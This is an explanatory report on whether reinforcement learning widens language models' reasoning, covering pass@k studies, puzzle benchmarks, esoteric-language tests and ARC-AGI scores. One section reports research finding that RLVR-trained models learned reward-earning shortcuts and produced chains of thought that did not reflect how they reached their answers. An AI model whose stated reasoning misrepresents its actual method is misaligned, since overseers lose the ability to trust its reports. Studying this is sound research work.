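Less varied output explains only part of the loss. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature, which makes sampling more random, until its output was as varied as the base model's, the trained model still trailed at large *k*. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave results close to GRPO's. On MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, however, models trained with all six algorithms scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model at 256 attempts, though the base model's score of 96.2% left little room for improvement.

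### Did the base model really solve them?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get about 64% of the problems right, so a high score with that many attempts need not involve any reasoning.

The researchers therefore read the chains of thought behind the rarest successes, on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K the base model had 25 such problems and solved 24 of them by valid reasoning at least once. The trained model also had 25 and solved 23 validly. For AIME they first discarded the problems that the base model could occasionally guess without reasoning, which left 18. Of the base model's seven rare successes, five were valid, one was invalid and one was unclear. Of the trained model's six, four were valid. The base model can therefore reason its way to answers that it seldom gives,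 but the counts are too close to show that it does so on more problems than the trained model. Programming gives better evidence for the crossing, because a program that passes a full set of tests is seldom a lucky guess.

The researchers then checked whether the trained model had solved any problems that the base model could not. On AIME, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not.

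They also measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions, and found it as low as on the solutions that the base model itself tends to write. They took this as a sign that RLVR had produced no new reasoning. But they used only two AIME problems, and because perplexity averages over tokens, it can miss a few decisive steps that the base model would almost never take. If a 1,000-token solution contains five tokens that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance under the base model, those five make the solution a million billion times less likely but raise its perplexity by only about 3.5%.

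Distillation trains a small model on a stronger model's written solutions. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, and unlike the RLVR models, the distilled model beat its base model at both small and large *k*. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new reasoning where RLVR cannot. The comparison does not show where R1 got that reasoning, because R1 had also gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. Its much larger base model may already have had the patterns, or RLVR may have produced them.

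### Does a one-in-a-hundred ability count?

Which problems a model can solve depends on how many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, but they argue that 128 to 1,024 attempts is practical. It is practical for a programmer with good tests, who can run the base model 256 times and keep whatever passes. Without a verifier, at a 1% success rate, the programmer would have to find the two or three working programs among the 256.

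RLVR trains the verifier's past judgements into the model's weights, so the model can favour good solutions to new problems without a verifier. This raised the share of unfamiliar problems that Yue and colleagues' model solved at the first attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%. The base model could not have done this on its own, though the gain may be described as better access to an ability it already had.

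On long problems, better access to existing abilities is hard to distinguish from new ability, because errors compound. A base model that gets each of ten steps right 30% of the time would almost certainly fail in all 1,024 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 35% of the time, even though it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

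Nathan Lambert, the lead author of *Tulu 3*, objects that the training sets in such comparisons are narrow. Training only on school and competition mathematics does little to develop other abilities, and Qwen's base model already solved 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites another complaint, that researchers often stop training after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to explore. If these objections are right, RLVR should widen what a model can do when it trains for long enough on problems that the base model cannot already solve.

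### Composing known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this on a task that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. They wrote 25 functions that change a string and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function puts marks around every character, and another deletes immediate repeats. In the first stage, Llama 3.1 8B learned what every function does by training on its own correct worked solutions. In the second, the prompts included only the functions' names, and the model had to predict the output of nested functions, such as func_16(func_15(x)). The researchers kept some functions out of the second stage and tested the model on combinations of those.

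| Second stage of training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions for pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| GRPO on pairs | 64% | 27% |

GRPO on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions, from 1% to 15%. On five nested functions, a model trained on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points at one attempt and by about 25 points at 1,024. On single functions and pairs, its lead shrank as attempts increased, as in Yue and colleagues' results. Yuan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier result partly to benchmarks that mix easy and hard problems, where shrinking leads on the easy ones can hide a new skill on the hard ones.

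Training on pairs also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Before it, more than half of the model's answers to problems with three functions ignored the nesting. Afterwards none did, and most errors came from getting a single function wrong. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. GRPO on strings alone raised accuracy on three-number games from about 17% to 35% in a model that had separately learned Countdown's basic moves, but a model that hadn't learned them failed completely.

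This is good evidence that RLVR can take a model past what its starting version reaches in a thousand attempts. It worked because the model sometimes got pairs right, which gave GRPO successes to reinforce, and what the model learned from pairs extended to deeper nesting. A sceptic could reply that Llama had already learned what a nested function is from the large amount of code in its training data, so RLVR only taught it to apply a familiar idea to unfamiliar functions. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real reasoning seldom divides so cleanly into parts.

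Plain fine-tuning may perform better on other tasks. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which training a model on its own correct answers performed almost as well as reinforcement learning, and therefore treats this method as a strong rival.

### Problems the base model never solves

A problem on which every attempt fails gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this with solutions from a teacher model. They sampled each training problem 256 times to find the ones that a model solved rarely or never. The teacher wrote full solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the student trained on the solutions before training with GRPO. The researchers repeated this cycle three times with five models of 7 or 8 billion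 parameters.

Curriculum training raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five sets of tests, the curriculum-trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had left unsolved.

That figure of 226 overstates the gain. By the researchers' calculation, 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. A model with a true rate of 0.3% that has just failed 256 times still has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts, with no training in between. Chance can also make a model fail a problem it solved before, so the net change is a fairer measure. The number of unsolved problems fell by 188, from 538 to 350, so the models also lost 38 problems they had solved before. Even these totals are approximate. For one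 Qwen model, the published pass rates imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the count gives 86.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B solves 17.7% of MATH500 problems on the first attempt, while Yue and colleagues measured 34.5%. Base models often format their answers badly, and when they lose marks for this, training that fixes the formatting looks like it improves reasoning.

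Most importantly, Cai and colleagues did not test models trained on the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation extends what a model can solve. The curriculum result fits their account if the teacher supplied the new reasoning and GRPO made it reliable. It also suggests that a few dozen solutions to the right problems may be enough to extend what a model can solve.

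### Longer and broader training

Researchers at NVIDIA argue that RLVR can enable a model to solve new problems without a teacher if it runs for long enough. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* summarises their ProRL paper as finding that prolonged training enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report by many of the same people, describes how they kept such a run going. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using about 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).

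The main danger was that the model would settle too soon on a narrow set of answers and stop exploring. To prevent this, the researchers sampled at a high temperature and let the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise faster than usual. They also kept GRPO's penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, but replaced that copy with a newer one whenever progress stalled. Yue and colleagues had found that a drift penalty sharply reduced pass@128, but they had kept the same copy throughout.

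First-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from better formatting, because the starting model had repeatedly put its answers in the wrong tags. On the harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no real progress, which the researchers attributed to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. The report shows that long training continues to raise scores, but it gives no scores for large numbers of attempts, so it cannot show that the trained model solves problems the starting model could not solve with many tries. The starting model had also already learned from R1's solutions, so this was not reinforcement learning applied to a pure base model.

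### Similar gains without training

If RLVR only makes a model favour its own best answers, a different way of sampling might do the same without further training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. A language model gives every complete answer a probability *p*. Their method, power sampling, picks answers in proportion to *p*⁴ instead of *p*, so an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

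Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but one token at a time. Suppose first step A leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and first step B leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. Low-temperature sampling compares the total probabilities of the first steps, 0.4 and 0.6, and at the equivalent setting it chooses B 84% of the time. Power sampling compares whole answers and chooses A 61% of the time. It is therefore less likely to take a probable first step that leads only to individually less probable answers.

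Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their program writes a stretch of text, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probability the base model assigns to each version. The method needs no verifier, but it repeats this process ten times per stretch and generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

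The table gives their first-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval consists of programming exercises and GPQA of advanced science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO on MATH problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, low temperature alone gives two-thirds of GRPO's gain, and power sampling gives 87%. Power sampling also keeps the base model's breadth, beating GRPO at every *k* above 1 and matching the base model at large *k*. Faster versions have followed. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports matching or beating GRPO on the first attempt, with less than a tenth of the original method's delay. *Power-SMC* (2026) also finds that power sampling keeps improving with more attempts after RLVR-trained models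 have stopped.

The GRPO models in Karan and Du's comparison were fairly weak baselines. Their GRPO training used only MATH problems, so it didn't cover the programming tasks in HumanEval. One of them, based on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, barely improved on MATH500, and its HumanEval score fell from 21.3% to 13.4%.

A year later, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) repeated the method with the same settings and found smaller gains. On MATH500, power sampling scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling, but 8 to 12 points lower than RLVR on all three base models. On AIME, it scored 5 to 14 points lower than RLVR. Some of the difference from the earlier result comes from the baseline, since the 2026 paper already used a fairly low temperature for ordinary sampling.

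There is also reason to expect power sampling to fail on hard problems. It never learns which answers are right, so it helps only where the base model already gives right answers a higher probability than wrong ones. If a correct solution has a probability of 1% and a wrong one 5%, power sampling raises the odds against the correct one from 5:1 to 625:1, whereas a verifier would reward the correct solution. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes RLVR's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make", a kind of change that average perplexity can hide.

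### How far the results reach

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and their evidence comes from small runs. Their own GRPO training used about 460,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, while Yuan, Cai and NVIDIA used models with 1.5 to 8 billion. More of the same training would probably not reverse the result, because pass@256 kept falling as training continued. The experiments that report a wider range of solvable problems changed what the model practised on or gave it outside help.

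In all of these experiments, the model needed something to build on. Llama could nest functions only after it had learned each one, and the skill transferred to Countdown only when the model already knew the basic moves. NVIDIA's model stalled on puzzles for which it lacked the basics, and Cai and colleagues brought in a teacher where the model had no successes. With that start, RLVR can teach a model to solve problems that its starting version would fail a thousand times. Ai2 calls this the second level of generalisation, combining skills learned separately. None of these experiments tests the third level on its own, in which a model has to give up a familiar method for a different one.

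## Puzzle tests: where written reasoning breaks down

Mathematical benchmarks give researchers little control over difficulty, because two problems in the same set may differ in method, length and how often they appear in training data. With a puzzle, researchers can increase the size while keeping the rules the same. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used four puzzles to test how large a problem models could solve using a chain of thought. They reported that accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, and concluded that reinforcement learning had not given these models a general ability to solve planning problems.

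They also suspected that familiar benchmarks overstate the models' abilities. People scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but models scored lower, as one would expect if the older questions had leaked into the models' training data.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

In the Tower of Hanoi, *n* discs of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disc at a time, never onto a smaller one, until the whole stack is on another peg. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 discs and 1,023 for 10. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue pieces swap sides along a line in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World is a version of the block-stacking puzzle that eggsyntax cited.

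The Apple team gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and no tools. A simulator replayed the moves, and an attempt failed if it contained a single illegal move. The team mainly compared models that write long chains of thought with closely related models that do not: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

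On the smallest puzzles, the models without long chains of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better, even when both kinds of model had the same number of tokens to spend. On MATH500, giving both kinds the same number of tokens had closed the gap. On large puzzles, both kinds failed almost completely. The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although most of the token allowance was still unused.

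The researchers then put the solution method in the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, this was the standard recursive procedure: move the top *n* − 1 discs out of the way, move the largest disc, then move the others back on top of it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before, which is striking because they no longer had to discover the method themselves.

Shojaee and colleagues found the same result with Checker Jumping and took this as proof that it wasn't limited to one famous puzzle. But the procedure they supplied for Checker Jumping was only to try each legal move and back up from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution. Only the Tower of Hanoi test isolates the ability to follow instructions.

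### Was the test fair?

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), blames the design of the experiment. (Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One objection is that the models ran out of tokens, or stopped because they were about to. Some outputs broke off, saying that the pattern continues and that the full list would be too long. But at about 10 tokens per move, a list for 8 discs takes some 2,600 tokens and one for 10 discs about 10,000. The 64,000-token limit is reached only at 13 discs, while most models collapsed before 9. An earlier draft of the reply put the limit at 6 or 7 discs by assuming that models rewrite the whole list after every move, but commenters pointed out that they don't.

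Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and argues that models misjudge how much room they have and cut their answers short. That would explain lists that end too soon, but not wrong moves near the beginning. With 10 discs, the first wrong move typically came about a tenth of the way through.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length objection by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still failed consistently at about 8 discs. Two copies working together struggled from 4 discs onwards, mostly because they moved discs back and forth legally without making progress. Output length therefore isn't the main cause of failure, although small errors could still add up, since one bad batch of moves spoiled the run.

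Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is correct. When the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple had scored models as failing at those sizes. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from their revised paper and replied that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. That puzzle is very small. By the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), three pairs and a boat have only 2⁷ = 128 possible arrangements, many of which break the rules.

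Only some models failed with three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-person boats, the kind Apple used for three pairs. It also solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but that puzzle is easier than its size suggests. One pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time, and because no pair is ever split up, the rule about agents is never broken. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

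Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. The models know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, so their collapse doesn't show that they can't find the method. For the same reason, neither their successes nor their failures on this puzzle are much evidence of how they handle unfamiliar problems. Apple's test mainly measures whether a model can carry out a long procedure without a mistake.

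### Do small errors explain the collapse?

Errors compound over the moves of a puzzle as they do over the steps of any long task. Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy would fall sharply as discs are added even if the chance of an error on each move stayed the same.

| Discs | Moves | Success at 0.1% error per move | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
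| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% | 8% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% | about 0% |

DeepSeek-R1's collapse looks much like this. The model solved 18.2% of its attempts with 8 discs, which implies an error rate of about 0.67% per move. At that rate, it would solve 3% of attempts with 9 discs, or less than one in 25 on average, and it did collapse at 9 discs.

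Shojaee and colleagues argue against this explanation by running R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. R1 then failed at 8 discs, one size earlier than with random sampling. This shows that unlucky sampling isn't to blame, but it doesn't rule out a steady error rate, because the most probable token can also be wrong. Temperature zero also gives essentially one answer per puzzle, and a model that succeeds 18% of the time will usually fail a single try.

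The positions of the first errors are better evidence, and they don't fit a constant error rate per move. With 8 discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, which implies an error rate of about 2%. With 10 discs, it came around move 100, which implies about 1%. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with 5 discs, which requires a rate of about 0.1%. If that rate had held with 8 discs, Claude would have solved three-quarters of the puzzles, and its first errors in the rest would have averaged about move 120.

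The error rate also does not rise steadily with puzzle size. Claude got past move 100 with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12. If the error rate were constant, the first error should come at about the same move in both. Single runs can differ this much by chance, but averages over 25 runs rarely would.

So compounding explains much of the steepness, but the models also became less accurate per move on larger puzzles. Lawsen mentions a possible reason. On large puzzles, models tend to go straight to the list of moves without writing out the position after each one, so they must keep track of the discs with no written record. That would also fit the shorter chains of thought near the collapse. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the best strategy and makes the model write out the position after every move, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a badly tracked position.

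### Disguising the problem

Researchers can also change a problem's surface details while keeping the solution method the same. A model that has learned the method should do equally well on every version. *GSM-Symbolic*, an earlier paper by several members of the Apple team, turned school word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. The models of the time did better with some values than with others, and adding an irrelevant remark lowered their scores.

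Models before o1-preview scored close to zero on disguised Blocksworld. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, have since run a far harder test and extended it to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, transport and the warehouse puzzle Sokoban. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in earlier tests. In the disguised version, random strings replaced every name. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

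| | All 360 problems, plain | All 360, disguised | 45 Blocksworld problems, plain | 45 Blocksworld, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. It ran for up to 30 minutes per problem on an ordinary processor core and used far less energy than the language models.

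Disguising the puzzles eliminated all of GPT-4.1's successes but only 6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The old Blocksworld scores are therefore evidence about models from 2023 and 2024, and no longer about language models in general. The models also found valid plans of several hundred steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729, so the breakdown Apple found within about 100 moves was not a general limit on the length of a correct solution.

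Recognising old problems under the disguise doesn't account for most of Gemini's success. Its chains of thought show that it often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone. It never identified the other four, yet it solved only 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer problems in them when they were disguised. A sceptic can reply that planning problems of all kinds are common in training data, and that the disguise changes only a problem's vocabulary, leaving it in the same formal language with the same kinds of rules.

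### Familiar algorithms in unfamiliar languages

Obscure programming languages differ from common ones in how programs are built, as well as in vocabulary. Brainfuck programs are written using eight one-character commands that move along a strip of memory cells and change their contents. A programmer who knows how to sort a list in Python must rebuild the method from these commands.

The Improbable AI experiment described earlier comes from *Position* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to argue for using rewards from the start to train models to reason. The six models tested averaged 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge, a language whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid. Nearly all the Befunge successes came from printing two-letter words, which every model could do at least 72% of the time when given ten examples. But none scored above 2% on programs for factorials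 or Fibonacci numbers, which they could easily write in Python.

Han and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for o1's lead over the other models. That lead was in Brainfuck, where o1 sorted a list correctly only 1% of the time. In Befunge, o1 scored zero on both harder tasks and printed words slightly less reliably than GPT-4o, which had no comparable training in reasoning.

Newer models haven't closed the gap. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, set 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence, in Brainfuck, Befunge and three even rarer languages. When they counted projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, they found about 685,000 tagged Python and 11 tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. With the language's documentation in the prompt, these were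 the scores of two leading models:

| | Brainfuck | Befunge | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one attempt | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4, up to five rounds with error messages | 6.2% | 11.2% | 0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt | 2.5% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to five rounds with error messages | 5.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |

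Three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. With or without the examples, no model solved a puzzle above the easiest of the four levels in a single attempt.

These numbers probably exaggerate the effect of unfamiliarity. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that some of the difficulty comes from the languages themselves, which were designed to be awkward for anyone to use. A program earned credit only if its output matched exactly on all six tests, and the limit of 32,000 tokens per response may have been tight for models that reason at length. Still, adding two numbers is a conceptually simple problem in any of these languages, and the models had the full documentation.

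Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appears in both sets of tests, plans almost as well with meaningless names as with ordinary ones, but it fails nearly every simple program when it has to build the solution from unfamiliar parts. This failure is close to Ai2's third level of generalisation, where a familiar method no longer works unchanged. It is the best evidence in these tests for the sceptics' view, because the models have plainly learned the algorithms but still can't apply them here.

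### Does the chain of thought produce the answer?

Apple's team also read the chains of thought to see where reasoning went wrong. In one River Crossing attempt with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly rejected several legal plans as breaking a rule. It then accepted a plan that left an actor with the wrong agent, and called that plan perfect. Treating such text as a record of how the model reached its answer assumes that the answer depends on the text.

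Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained small models with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle and reasoning task. To measure whether a chain mattered, they cut it off after each token and checked how probable the model's final answer already was. They then averaged the difference between these probabilities and the probability after the full chain, using a measure that is zero when the two are equal. Suppose the full chain gives the answer a probability of 90%. If the model would have given it 90% before writing anything, the score is 0. If the probability stays at 10% until the last few tokens, the score is about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

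For Qwen2.5-3B, the model they studied most closely, the score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Accuracy often rose anyway. On one task that involved transforming grids of numbers, the model became more accurate while its chains shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results.

A low score doesn't prove that a chain is useless, because a model that works out the answer in the first tenth of its chain and spends the rest checking it would also score low. Yu and colleagues therefore trained the same model to answer immediately, without a chain. On tasks where chains scored low on both this measure and another model's ability to recover the answer from them, the version without a chain was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the remaining tasks, the version trained with a chain was 18 points more accurate.

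The chains could become useful on the first kind of task too. The researchers took eight tasks with scores near zero and trained the model on worked explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini before starting RLVR. Without explanations, accuracy levelled off at about 30%. With more explanations, up to 512, it reached roughly 50 to 63%, and the model's answers depended much more on the text. With RLVR alone, the model had learned a shortcut that earned some reward, but not a better method that it could learn from examples. Rewarding the model directly for chains that affected its answer also made its answers depend more on the text, but didn't raise accuracy.

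These models have at most 7 billion parameters, and many of the tasks are short enough to answer without written steps. A network that does a fixed amount of computation per token can't skip the written steps for a plan of several hundred moves, so the finding shouldn't be extended to the longest puzzles. It still weakens arguments that rest on reading chains of thought, because a model that writes a muddled chain may have a working method, and even a clear chain may not describe the method the model used.

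## ARC-AGI: how much of the score belongs to the model

In the obscure programming languages, models failed to rebuild algorithms they already knew. Chollet's ARC puzzles (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) don't even have a known algorithm to rebuild, because each puzzle has its own hidden rule. Language models now score above 90% on the first two versions. On the third, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on what the software around it kept between moves.

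### Grids and games

Versions 1 (2019) and 2 (2025) of ARC-AGI have the same format. The solver usually sees two to six pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after a change. It must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness.

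Here is a made-up puzzle that is much smaller than a real one. Numbers stand for colours, 0 is an empty cell, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 2 0 0 / 0 0 3 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 2 0 3 |
| Second example | 0 4 0 / 0 1 0 / 0 0 5 | 0 0 0 / 0 4 0 / 0 1 5 |
| Test | 6 0 0 / 0 0 2 / 6 0 0 | ? |

The rule that coloured cells fall until something stops them fits both examples. They don't all move down two rows, because the 3 in the first example moves only one. They don't all reach the bottom row either, because the 4 in the second example stops in the middle row, above the 1. Under this rule, the lower 6 in the test grid stays where it is, the upper 6 lands on top of it and the 2 drops to the bottom, giving 0 0 0 / 6 0 0 / 6 0 2. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

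For version 2, Chollet's team removed the puzzles that a program could solve by brute force, and usually combined two or more rules in each puzzle. A harder form of the example might let the cells fall and then recolour any that landed on another cell.

Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is before it can plan. It receives each screen as text and replies with one action. The action may be a click, whose position ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* defines by two coordinates from 0 to 63.

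ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by the two models, both of which scored below 1%. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3* retells two of Claude's failures. In one game, Claude finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleports the character. The second level required precise shape matching, and Claude failed because of that belief. In another game, it worked out on the first level that things move in mirror image, but on the second it started to believe in nonexistent rules, such as drilling. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, sometimes including the right one, but struggled to settle on one and act on it.

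### What counts as the human level

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of its tasks. That figure is for groups of people, and ARC Prize set the standard differently for each version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tried the private tasks of version 1 scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task. For version 2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and ARC Prize kept only the tasks that at least two of them had solved.

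For version 3, ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. That is a fairly low bar for calling a game solvable. If each person had only a 40% chance of finishing a game, the game would still qualify 95% of the time.

The score for version 3 uses a stricter standard, which The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes. The baseline for each game is the second-best of the ten first-time players. On each level that the model completes, its score is

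(baseline player's actions ÷ model's actions)²

with a maximum of 100%. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes without losing points. If the baseline player took 10 actions, the scores are:

| Model's actions | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 15 | 44% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

Later levels count for more because they require a better understanding of the game. To save money, ARC Prize planned to stop models once they had taken five times as many actions as humans.

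The squaring penalises a model that tries things at random until something works. It also makes the scores easy to misread. A model could finish every level and still score about 8% if it used about three and a half times the baseline's actions. Yet when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took this to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten. He also said that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game records that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score of 100% represents a player well above the typical one.

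### From o3 to Astra

OpenAI's o3 made the first large advance on version 1. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview of the model had scored 75.7% within the foundation's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had included public ARC practice puzzles in the model's training. On version 2, which appeared three months later, reasoning models scored only a few percent.

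That gap closed in little more than a year. The best entry in the 2025 public competition scored 24% on version 2, at a cost of $0.20 per task according to ARC Prize. By July 2026, Anthropic's model had scored 90.4% on version 2 and 97.5% on version 1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had also passed 90% on both, at a cost per task that Alberto calls negligible.

Version 3 put the leading models back near zero, and then they improved even faster. These were successive high scores in 2026 with ARC Prize's own harness:

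| Model | Score on version 3 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (March) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

ARC Prize measures these scores on unpublished games. It calls this set semi-private, because the games pass through the companies' servers during testing. The companies agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some may leak over time. ARC Prize gives the models no tools for running code or searching the web.

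ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results with two harnesses and several levels of reasoning effort. Costs are for the whole run, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
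| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

All of these runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows. More reasoning generally made them cheaper, because Astra needed fewer actions to finish each game and so made fewer requests.

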